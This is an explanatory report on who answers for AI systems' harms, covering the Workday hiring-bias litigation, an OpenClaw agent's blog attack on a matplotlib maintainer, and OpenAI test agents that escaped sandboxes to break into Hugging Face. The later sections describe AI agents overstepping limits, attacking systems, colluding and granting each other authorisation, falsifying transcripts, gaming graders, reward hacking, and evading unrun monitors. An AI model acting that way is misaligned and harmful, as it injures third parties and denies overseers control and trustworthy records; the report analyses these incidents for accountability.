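Workday objected that hundreds of millions of people might be able to join the case, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep applicants from hearing about the case.

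*EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Seyfarth, criticises the order for giving more weight to what Mobley claims the products do than to Workday's evidence of what they actually do. That description is fair, but the legal test at this stage is deliberately low because meeting it only means that applicants receive a notice. Lin also worried that if judges weighed incomplete evidence so early, companies would gain by withholding documents until they had won. Workday's evidence consisted of extracts from the plaintiffs' testimony, four written answers and one declaration.

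In March 2026, the court let the disparate-impact claims continue and allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite some of their disability and California claims, according to Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026) reports that in June, Lin allowed claims under California's employment law even for applicants outside the state, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designed, ran and controlled its tools from its California headquarters. The place where an employer rejected an applicant did not determine whether that law applied.

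Workday had argued that it couldn't be liable under California law if the employer wasn't. According to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Lin disagreed because an agent can be directly liable for its own conduct. She also let one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, argue that the software can infer illness from gaps in employment. Workday had objected only that the plaintiff wasn't allowed to add this argument, so the ruling is little evidence of its strength. Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants for procedural reasons.

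In July, the court refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September, the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

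| Question | Plaintiffs | Workday | The court so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can a vendor be liable as the employer's agent? | Yes | No | Yes, if employers delegated hiring functions to it |
| Do the tools take part in rejecting applicants? | Yes, sometimes automatically | No, customers decide | Plausible, but not decided |
| Do they disadvantage protected groups? | Yes: Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people | No | Plausible, but not decided |
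| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Yes | No | Dismissed in 2024 for lack of supporting facts |
| Did the AI score the people who joined the age collective? | Yes | No evidence for most of them | Hearing in March 2027 |

### How a combination can discriminate

The whole chain might treat applicants unfairly even if Workday's model was fair on its own. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that bias can arise from the way components interact. A parser that turns résumés into fields may be unbiased by itself but still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off score. They reviewed research and regulations and did not measure a real chain, but a simple invented example shows that such bias can occur.

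One company makes a parser that reads job titles and dates equally accurately for men and women but leaves out the line in which an applicant explains a career break. A second company makes a ranking model and tests it on complete records, where men and women both score 60 on average. Without the explanations, the model marks down applicants who have had career breaks. More of the women have had them, so the women's average falls to 57. Assume the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

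The effect of those three points depends on the cut-off that the employer chooses:

| Cut-off | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate as a share of men's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 84% | 76% | 90% |
| 70 | 16% | 10% | 61% |

Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of discrimination that the employer has to justify. This chain meets that threshold when the cut-off score is 50 but not when it is 70. The parser's maker tested for accuracy, the ranking company tested with complete records, and the employer raised the cut-off because it had too many applicants, but none of them tested the whole chain as it was being used.

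Companies can also combine instructions without seeing each other's. The maker of a language model may write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A company that builds a product on the model can then add its own instructions. In *Position is Power* (2025), Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues tested one effect of this layering by giving six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. The position alone changed how the models portrayed people and what they decided about them.

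An applicant can't see any of these layers, and a vendor that tests a sentence in one position may not learn its effect in another. The experiment varied where information appeared and didn't test real instructions from several companies, so it doesn't show how often such layers conflict in practice.

Testing the whole chain is the obvious remedy, and New York City has tried to require something like it. Its Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary. Sharma and Molamohammadi report that researchers found only 5% of employers had posted the reports. The law puts no duties on vendors, which can decline to take part by citing trade secrets. It also leaves unclear what counts as "the tool" when a parser, a ranking model and a cut-off come from different places. An employer could audit only the ranking model, publish a good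 result and still use the chain in the example.

### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains why nobody may be able to test the whole system. It defines an algorithmic supply chain as several organisations that contribute to producing, deploying and using an AI system, with data flowing between them. In Nissenbaum's account of many hands, a vendor could assemble other people's components into a finished product. Now suppliers often run their own components and sell access to them, so a component can change after a customer has tested it.

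Cobbe and colleagues identify four features of these chains. Interdependent organisations share the work of production, deployment and use. The organisations and data flows keep changing. Large providers increasingly operate across several markets and at several stages of the chain. And many chains come to depend on the same few providers.

Workday reportedly counts two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies as customers. An applicant can try another company if one recruiter misjudges them, but if a single model undervalues them, the same error may recur at every employer that has turned it on. This is another reason not to treat Mobley's applications as 100 independent attempts.

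The "accountability horizon" is the limit of what an organisation in the chain can see. Cobbe and colleagues say organisations may understand little about others only one or two steps away. An employer that receives a "low" match rating doesn't see the data behind the model, and the ranking company may not know what cut-off the employer uses.

Contracts create part of the horizon in Workday's case. Workday hosts the applicants' data and confirmed in court that it can look up an applicant's score with a customer's consent. It says its contracts otherwise bar it from looking. People wrote those terms, often for the good reason of protecting applicants' privacy, and could write terms that allowed joint testing.

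Some engineers also consider themselves responsible only for their own component. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Many did not think the questions in responsible AI guidelines were theirs to answer, and left them to people earlier or later in the chain. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite the same problem, that developers feel they can't control work outside their own module.

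This attitude is reasonable for some faults. The parser's developers can't check every model a customer might connect to it. But they know the parser leaves out the explanation of a career break, and they could say so in the documentation.

### Dividing responsibility between employer and vendor

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The organisation that uses the AI would still carry the main responsibility, but regulators would also recognise its suppliers' role. Microsoft funded the research, which concerns fields such as financial services, not hiring. The four criteria are still a useful test here because they can divide responsibility more finely than the Software Responsibility Attribution System, which offers a choice between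 two models.

| Criterion | Employer | Workday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution | Writes the requirements, turns features on, acts on the results | Supplies the model and the match categories |
| Knowledge | Knows its vacancies and its applicants, but not how the model works | Knows how the model works and has tested it for bias, but says it can't freely look at customers' data |
| Control | Can ignore the match or turn the feature off | Can change or withdraw the model |
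| Capacity to prevent harm | Can compare results for different groups of its own applicants | Can test before release, warn customers and correct the model |

The criteria work well when one party is mainly at fault. In Lin's hypothetical, the vendor built the biased rule, knew about it and could have removed it, so nearly all the responsibility is the vendor's. The employer might still share some if it had noticed that no Morehouse graduate ever reached an interview and hadn't asked why. If an employer instead asks for "recent graduates" and the software ranks older people lower as a result, most of the responsibility is the employer's.

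The criteria work less well for the chain with the parser. All three companies contributed and each controlled one part, but none knew about the disparity. If ignorance reduces responsibility, a company gains by not testing, as it could under the Singapore test. Reed and colleagues' fourth criterion can correct this, but only if regulators ask what a company could have discovered at reasonable cost. The employer could have counted the men and women who scored above 70. The ranking company could have run its tests on the parser's real output instead of complete records. Both therefore bear more responsibility than their ignorance suggests, and the employer probably bears the most, because it chose the cut-off and could see who passed it.

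The four criteria have no weights, so they don't yield percentages of responsibility. That may not matter much, since the Miami jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility without a formula. But those jurors had heard evidence about what each side did, and job applicants may never obtain comparable evidence.

### Evidence that applicants can't obtain

In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could withhold the results of its bias tests from the plaintiffs. Attorney-client privilege covered the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the purpose of the tests was legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by stating publicly, outside the lawsuit, that it tests for bias. Maatman, Brown and Underwood summarise the order in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

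The tests are probably the best evidence of what Workday knew. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing too, to protect the results from disclosure. A company that does this can learn whether its model discriminates without applicants being able to find out, which makes the knowledge criterion very hard for outsiders to apply.

Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. A year earlier, Lin had noted that the contracts let Workday use the data under a court order, and thought Workday could probably get what it needed to notify applicants. Beeler held that this clause did not give Workday the legal "control" that would require it to produce the data, since it had no right to obtain the data on demand. Some employers had responded to the plaintiffs' demands by telling them to ask Workday, and Beeler encouraged everyone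 to cooperate.

The plaintiffs won access to reports on the make-up of Workday's own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, so the reports may show whether it had reason to suspect a disparity, but they can't show how the tools affected applicants to thousands of other employers.

Workday now relies on some of the gaps, pointing out that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

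That comparison would seriously weaken the plaintiffs' case if it covered all applicants. If older people fared equally badly relative to younger ones with the AI on or off, the AI would probably not be the cause. But Workday is comparing reports from people who joined a lawsuit because employers had rejected them, so similar outcomes are to be expected. A proper test would compare success rates by age at employers with the features on and off, allowing for differences in jobs and qualifications. Together, the employers and Workday hold the records needed for that test.

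Courts or legislators could put the burden of proof on the companies, which hold the evidence, by presuming that an AI score contributed to a rejection unless company records show otherwise. Bryson would similarly treat careless record-keeping as negligence. The EU's AI Act puts duties on both suppliers and users of hiring systems. Such a presumption would sometimes be unfair to an employer that had turned the feature off, but that employer could easily prove it, while Mobley can't tell from a rejection email whether Unum had turned it on.

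## AI agents whose operators were hidden

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library matplotlib. Shambaugh could not name anyone behind the agent, whereas Derek Mobley could name the company whose software had processed his applications. In the same weeks, Moltbook, a new social network for AI agents, became famous for posts that many readers took to be the agents' own ideas, though people had probably prompted many of them.

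### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Programmers download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. After a surge of poor code written with AI, its maintainers required every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. On GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement in response to a request labelled "Good first issue", according to Willison (2026). Shambaugh recognised the account as an AI agent's and closed the proposal.

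According to Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then looked up his past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. It published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog that accused him of rejecting the code out of insecurity and prejudice and presented some invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

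The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use tools on its owner's computer. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that plain text files shape each agent's behaviour. OpenClaw adds one of these files, SOUL.md, to the model's prompt each time the agent starts up, and the agent can edit the file. Periodic "heartbeats" start the agent even when nobody is talking to it.

Shambaugh's place in this chain is like that of the plumber who emailed an honest invoice. His refusal was routine, but it became the input to a model that could publish its output without anyone's approval.

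### What the operator says they did

Six days after the attack, someone who said they were the agent's operator posted an anonymous statement on its blog. They called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They said they had given it its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The table compares the operator's account, as Shambaugh reproduces it, with what outsiders can check.

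| Decision | The operator's account | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Find and fix bugs in scientific software, and propose the changes | The agent's GitHub activity fits this |
| Schedule | The agent set its own reminders to look for projects and replies | The account was active day and night |
| Blog | The agent was to write often, including about its dealings on GitHub | The blog existed before the attack |
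| Replies | "you respond, dont ask me" | Nothing, because the messages are private |
| Personality | The text of SOUL.md | The agent posted a matching copy without the last few lines, but the operator could have altered both |
| The attack | No instruction to attack, and no review before publication | Nothing directly |

SOUL.md includes the line "Your a scientific programming God!" and instructions for the agent to have strong opinions, champion free speech, push back against humans or AIs that try to intimidate it, and not stand down when it is right. Its "only real rule" is not to be an asshole or leak private information, and "everything else is fair game". The file contains no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was compared with the elaborate prompts people use to get round a model's safety training.

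The file also includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. The operator doesn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech appeared or changed. Spelling mistakes in some lines suggest a human author, while others read like AI text. The operator may have written a combative personality or only let one develop, and outsiders can't tell which without the file's edit history.

The statement is also unclear at a crucial point. Between two denials, the operator writes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", where a "not" is probably missing.

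Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. Activity records that Shambaugh compiled with a reader's help show that the account worked for 59 hours without a break and that the attack appeared eight hours in. The long posts also appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them.

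That makes a human author very unlikely. It is much weaker evidence against a human having instructed the agent, because one short message to a running agent would have left the same public record. The apology and the absence of further attacks are evidence against trolling. Someone launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, which suggests a possible profit motive, but Shambaugh thinks unrelated opportunists more likely launched it. The operator's private messages could settle the question, but only the operator is known to have them.

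### Creating a risk without intending the attack

If the operator's account is true, they told the agent to propose code to strangers, handle the replies alone and write publicly about it, and its personality file included an instruction not to back down. Maintainers refuse code every day, so sooner or later the agent would have a proposal refused and publish something about the refusal that no human had read.

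The operator could foresee a hostile post about somebody without foreseeing one about Shambaugh in particular. The Singapore appeal judges reasoned the same way about programmers of trading software, as Grodzinsky and colleagues do about developers of learning systems.

The operator has a partial defence. SOUL.md included an instruction not to be an asshole, and Shambaugh himself knew of no earlier attack of this kind outside a laboratory, so a hobbyist might reasonably have expected rude comments at worst. But it would have taken the operator very little effort to tell the agent to save its posts as drafts, as Microsoft's Payables Agent does with invoices.

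If the agent itself added "Don't stand down" to the file, the operator would be responsible for letting an agent with public accounts rewrite its own instructions and for not checking what it had written, but not for choosing those words.

The operator's conduct after publication is harder to defend, because they no longer needed foresight to know about the problem. When the agent told them about the negative feedback, they replied "you should act more professional" and left it running until they came forward. They could have deleted the post, removed the agent's access to the blog or turned the agent off. A comment from the agent's account nevertheless argued that a boss can dismiss a worker, while an operator can do little beyond adding a note to the prompt.

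Legal liability is more doubtful. Shambaugh's early posts called the attack defamatory, but in March he told Weiss that he didn't consider it libellous, because the false parts were not materially damaging (Weiss, 2026, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*). The operator may owe him an explanation and an apology, but not damages.

### Using the time of a post to detect human prompting

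Moltbook opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to have claimed consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". A February study, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), treated the site as an "AI-only society" and found that its agents adapted little to one another. If people were prompting many of those agents, the study's findings partly reflect human behavior.

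Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate posts that agents made on their own from posts that people prompted by looking at when agents posted. Moltbook's instructions told agents to wait at least four hours between visits to the site. An agent left to its own schedule should therefore post fairly regularly, while a person might prompt an agent at any time.

The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. If the gaps average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour, the coefficient is 0.25. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, accounts above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed.

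The data covered 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over the site's first fourteen days. Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed for classification. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed.

This research found human influence in about 54% of the Moltbook accounts that posted often enough to classify, which excludes 82% of all accounts. An account can count as human-influenced because its owner sometimes prompts it, even if a language model writes every word. Shambaugh cites the figure as the share of Moltbook's activity produced by humans posing as bots, but it is a share of accounts.

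Li also traced six famous themes to the first post containing certain keywords. The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts with irregular timing, and the first anti-human post came from an account with mixed timing. Li could not classify the accounts behind the other two first posts. One of those two themes, agents' talk of "my human", had another human source in Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had "helped your human with".

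No theme began with a clearly autonomous account, which Li treats as important evidence that people staged the most dramatic content. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time. The keywords are also too broad. "Humans are" counted as anti-human, so a post saying that humans are pleasant to work with would have matched.

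The evidence of human control is stronger for four accounts that posted 131,399 comments, about a third of those collected in the first part of the study. Nearly all the comments with readable dates were posted on 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds. Li concludes that someone coordinated the accounts with a script, though their varied wording leaves it unclear whether one person ran all four.

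### How the timing method can err

A script that posts every four hours would look autonomous under Li's main measure, even if a person had written every post in advance. Li acknowledges that operators could schedule prompts to imitate an agent's natural rhythm.

Errors in the other direction are also likely, because an agent doesn't have to post every time it checks the site. If it checks every four hours and posts at random half the time, its coefficient will be about 0.71, which puts it in the mixed group. To fall below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks.

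The regular accounts don't fit the four-hour schedule very well either. Their median rate was 11.3 posts a day, but an agent that runs every four hours can visit only six times a day. It could post several times per visit, but then the gaps between its posts would be uneven. Many of these accounts were probably running on some other timer, which a person may have set.

Li had no set of posts whose true origin was known, and relied mainly on an outage to test the method. A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January, and owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that human-operated agents came back first, which would support the classification. But elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that the scheduled agents returned first. Li also says the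 outage lasted 44 hours, but the dates in the paper imply about 68.

The outage may even have produced the pattern. If an agent posted exactly every four hours, 20 times before the outage and 20 times after it, its coefficient of variation would be zero without the interruption. A single 68-hour gap would raise it to about 1.8, and a 44-hour gap to about 1.3. Either figure would put the agent in the human-influenced group despite its regular schedule. Li describes no correction for this. Accounts that resumed soon after the restart had often been posting before the outage, so they were especially likely to have such a gap in their records.

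These problems make the 54.8% figure unreliable, but other evidence still points to human involvement in Moltbook. As Li recounts, the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and 404 Media reported that the exposed database let people post as any agent.

### Knowing the cause and knowing the person

Whether a person specified an agent's behaviour is a separate question from whether anyone can identify that person. Cases from markets, roads and social media supply every combination of answers:

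| Event | Did a person specify the behaviour? | Can the public identify who answers for it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B2C2's sale of ether at 10 bitcoin | Yes, Boonen chose the price | Yes, B2C2 |
| Waymo's taxis driving through construction zones | Presumably not | Yes, Waymo |
| The flood of comments on Moltbook | Almost certainly, with a script | No |
| MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh | Probably not | No |

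Even if Shambaugh had proved that the operator dictated every word, he would have had nobody to hold to account, because he did not know who the operator was. He told Weiss that the only way to find out was to subpoena GitHub for an email address, then subpoena the email provider, and hope that the records identified a person. California's regulator did not have this problem with Waymo, which it could restrict without finding anyone who had told a taxi to enter a construction zone.

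A smaller incident that week went better because the person responsible was known. The technology site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article that included quotations an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. Shambaugh recounts that the reporter apologised and took responsibility, and that the site retracted the article, so readers didn't have to decide how autonomous the tool had been.

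Moltbook's new terms make users "solely responsible" for their agents "whether they act autonomously or otherwise", AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* reports. Meta had agreed to buy the site days earlier, on 10 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The rule only helps if someone can find the user. When the site started, owners needed only an unverified account on X, and 31% of the owner accounts that Li examined had no followers, a sign that people may have created them just for Moltbook.

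### Tying agents to identifiable people

Shambaugh wants rules on AI identification, traceable ownership and operator liability, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them. One way to make ownership traceable is to attach a unique code, called an agent identifier, to everything an agent posts. A registry would link the code to the operator, as with a car's number plate.

Authenticated delegation would add proof that the operator had authorised the agent, and for what:

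1. The operator proves their identity to a trusted organisation, such as a bank.
2. They sign a digital credential that names the agent, lists what it may do and sets an expiry date.
3. The agent presents the credential to a site such as GitHub.
4. The site checks the signature and refuses any action that isn't on the list.

If MJ Rathbun had held a credential that covered code proposals but not blog posts, a site that checked it would have blocked the attack. If the credential had covered blog posts, it would have recorded the operator's decision to allow them. It would not have shown what the operator told the agent in private, so it could not have established whether anyone ordered the attack. Such a credential also would not cover work that agents hand to one another inside a system, and an agent with no owner would have nobody to sign for it.

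A credential can also identify the wrong person. The Moltbook breach exposed about 1.5 million agent keys, and anyone with one could post as somebody else's agent. Owners would need a quick way to cancel a stolen key, and a court would have to treat the signature as evidence the owner could rebut.

The main objection to identifying operators is privacy. Many people contribute to open-source software under pseudonyms, some because an employer or a government might punish them. An identified operator can also be punished out of proportion to the offence. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic but withheld them to avoid a "witch hunt". A registry of names would also attract thieves, and Moltbook failed to protect its keys.

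One reply is that the organisation that checked an operator's identity could vouch to sites that a real person stands behind the agent, and disclose the name only under a court order. Victims can already ask courts to unmask people, so this would mostly make those requests more likely to succeed. This arrangement offers little protection to operators in a country whose courts do what the government wants, and they would need an organisation abroad to hold their names.

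Another reply is that the requirement would apply only to agents that act without supervision, leaving people free to write anonymously themselves, but sites would then have to tell agents from people. Shambaugh considered himself lucky, he told Weiss, because MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an agent and its writing didn't sound human. This disclosure contributed to the rejection of its code, which gives other operators a reason not to label their agents. If sites responded by making everyone prove they were human, people who had never run an agent would lose privacy.

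Sites could avoid much of this by asking for credentials only where an unsupervised agent can do serious harm. An anonymous agent could still submit code to matplotlib, where a maintainer reviews it before anyone uses it, but it would need an accountable operator to publish claims about a named person. This wouldn't stop someone from hosting an agent's posts on their own server, but it would make a large audience harder to reach.

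## OpenAI's test agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was running broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI had started the agents on a routine test and had not told any of them to attack Hugging Face. It didn't find out until a week after the attack ended, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator knew about that agent and stayed hidden. Everyone now agrees that the agents were OpenAI's, but California and OpenAI disagree about whether the company should have foreseen the attack.

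### The test and the message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, a model must exploit a given flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses such tests to find out what a malicious user could do with a model and which safeguards the model needs before release.

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated virtual computer, called a sandbox, with no internet access.

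The agents needed ordinary software packages for their work, so OpenAI let them all fetch packages from one internal service that could download them from the internet. Some agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in this service. One agent's output then became another's input, which turned the separate tests into a chained pipeline that nobody had designed. Unlike the invoice chain, where a consultant chose every connection, people had chosen only the shared service that made these connections possible.

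About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the trouble came from tasks that may have no solution. Before July, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and in some of those the specified flaw doesn't allow a break-in. The 198 tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

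Many agents soon obtained their flags by cheating, but they expected the automated grader to check how they had done it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that they were searching for the answers. Either way, the attack gained the agents nothing, because the grader OpenAI used didn't check how an agent had found its flag.

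### The attack and its discovery

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents entered Hugging Face's systems using previously unknown software flaws and login credentials that users had left exposed online. They ran code on 41 servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

One agent became a manager, though no one at OpenAI had given it that role. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from this agent, either directly or through other agents.

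Agents also accepted permission from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning of an agent that stopped because it had no authorisation to harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the other agent had no more authority than it did. Some agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began quickly joined in.

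Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, Fortune (2026) reported. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions. The company cut off the intruders' access on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

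On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had touched OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led staff to look at OpenAI's own research systems, which its agents had gone on to attack, and they began stopping the tests. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when Hugging Face said it had already cancelled them because of the break-in, as Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

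Shambaugh would have needed subpoenas to trace MJ Rathbun's operator. Hugging Face needed OpenAI to search its own files, which OpenAI did only because the agents had also attacked it.

### Who investigated what

METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and the contents of the message board. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published findings, and METR states that any important removal is disclosed in the text.

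The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they say were often unreliable. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore estimates. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. METR saw only minor tests of this kind but couldn't rule out others that were harder to detect. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different records, but a court that relied on these logs would have to find out whether they do.

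METR studied the agents and not OpenAI's staff, which is the main limit on using its findings to assign responsibility. OpenAI and METR agreed to exclude how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how the company handled the incident. Nearly everything the public knows about the human decisions therefore comes from OpenAI. The company's admissions are more credible than its excuses because it has little reason to invent facts that count against it.

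### The choices behind the test

The table separates what OpenAI has acknowledged from what California alleges in its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

| Decision | Documented by OpenAI | Alleged by California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to test | It gave hacking tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, to a model trained for persistence | It knew that its models were dangerous and unpredictable |
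| Safeguards | It left out protections that its public products have | It did so deliberately, despite knowing the risks |
| Test environment | Agents shared a package service that could reach the internet | It had evidence that the environment could not contain the models |
| Monitoring | It didn't run its reasoning monitors on these tests | It had assured the public of constant oversight |
| Response to warnings | It restarted the tests on 7 July after an earlier compromise | It ignored or missed the signs because it put growth ahead of safety |

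OpenAI had a good reason for some of this. Its public products include filters that block requests for help with hacking. If the filters had been on, the test would have measured them instead of the model's abilities, and OpenAI could have underestimated what a criminal who got round them might do with the model.

That reason doesn't extend to monitoring, because watching an agent doesn't make it worse at hacking. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's reasoning and flags dangerous plans. It ran this software on many training runs and on most of the coding agents its staff used, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That claim rests on a test that engineers ran when they already knew what to look for, as with Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, and OpenAI had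 improved its monitors in the meantime. The test is good evidence that OpenAI could have monitored the agents, but weaker evidence that doing so would have worked.

The agents' instructions also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks surrounding systems during ExploitGym. With ChatGPT's standing instructions and software, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate with the simpler set-up used in tests. Such instructions might have made the agents less inventive at hacking, so OpenAI would have had to decide whether to accept that loss.

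People had also made choices earlier, during training. OpenAI told one agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. People had chosen to reward a correct result, and the automated check they relied on didn't detect how the agent had produced it, so training reinforced cheating that nobody had decided to teach.

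### Warnings from May to July

Agents first left messages in the package service on 12 May, when one needed a missing file for a training task. OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice what was happening before the attack.

| Date | What the agents had done | Who noticed | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team | The information did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
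| 27 June | Probed the internal network and used the package service as a message board | On-call responders, after an alert | Advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Taken control of the package service and overloaded it | Incident responders, after an outage | Took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and withdrew the shared credentials |
| 7 July | | | Restarted the hacking tests |
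| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | Security staff, after an alert | Stopped the tests and discovered the link to Hugging Face |

The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the package service as a message board. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling the 5 July compromise were not aware of the board or of the significance of the agents' communication. Like the invoice reader's confidence figures, this information was lost at the hand-off.

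OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs. If Thompson is right about the September 11 commission, the review will be of little use unless it establishes which office should have told the leaders. OpenAI has begun to name overseers in advance, as Thompson recommends, by writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

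The staff have a partial defense. An alert about an agent probing a network is less alarming during a hacking test than elsewhere. Before the restart, they had blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The agents got out again through one that neither OpenAI nor the service's maker had known about, so the failure of the repair does not by itself show that the company was careless.

But the repair dealt only with the route the agents had taken, not with their tendency to look for one. Two days after OpenAI found that agents had taken over a service they were only supposed to download from, it restarted the same kind of test on the same research model without its reasoning monitors, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

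### "No human directed" and "entirely foreseeable"

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it proves that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". California's lawyers reject what they call science-fiction fantasies of rogue AI. They argue that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

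The two statements are compatible. OpenAI's is about who chose the act, and is true on the available evidence, while California's is about what OpenAI could have expected. A farmer who leaves a gate open doesn't direct the bull onto the road, but can still foresee that it may go there. Even OpenAI's version includes the condition that proper safeguards were missing, and OpenAI had left them out.

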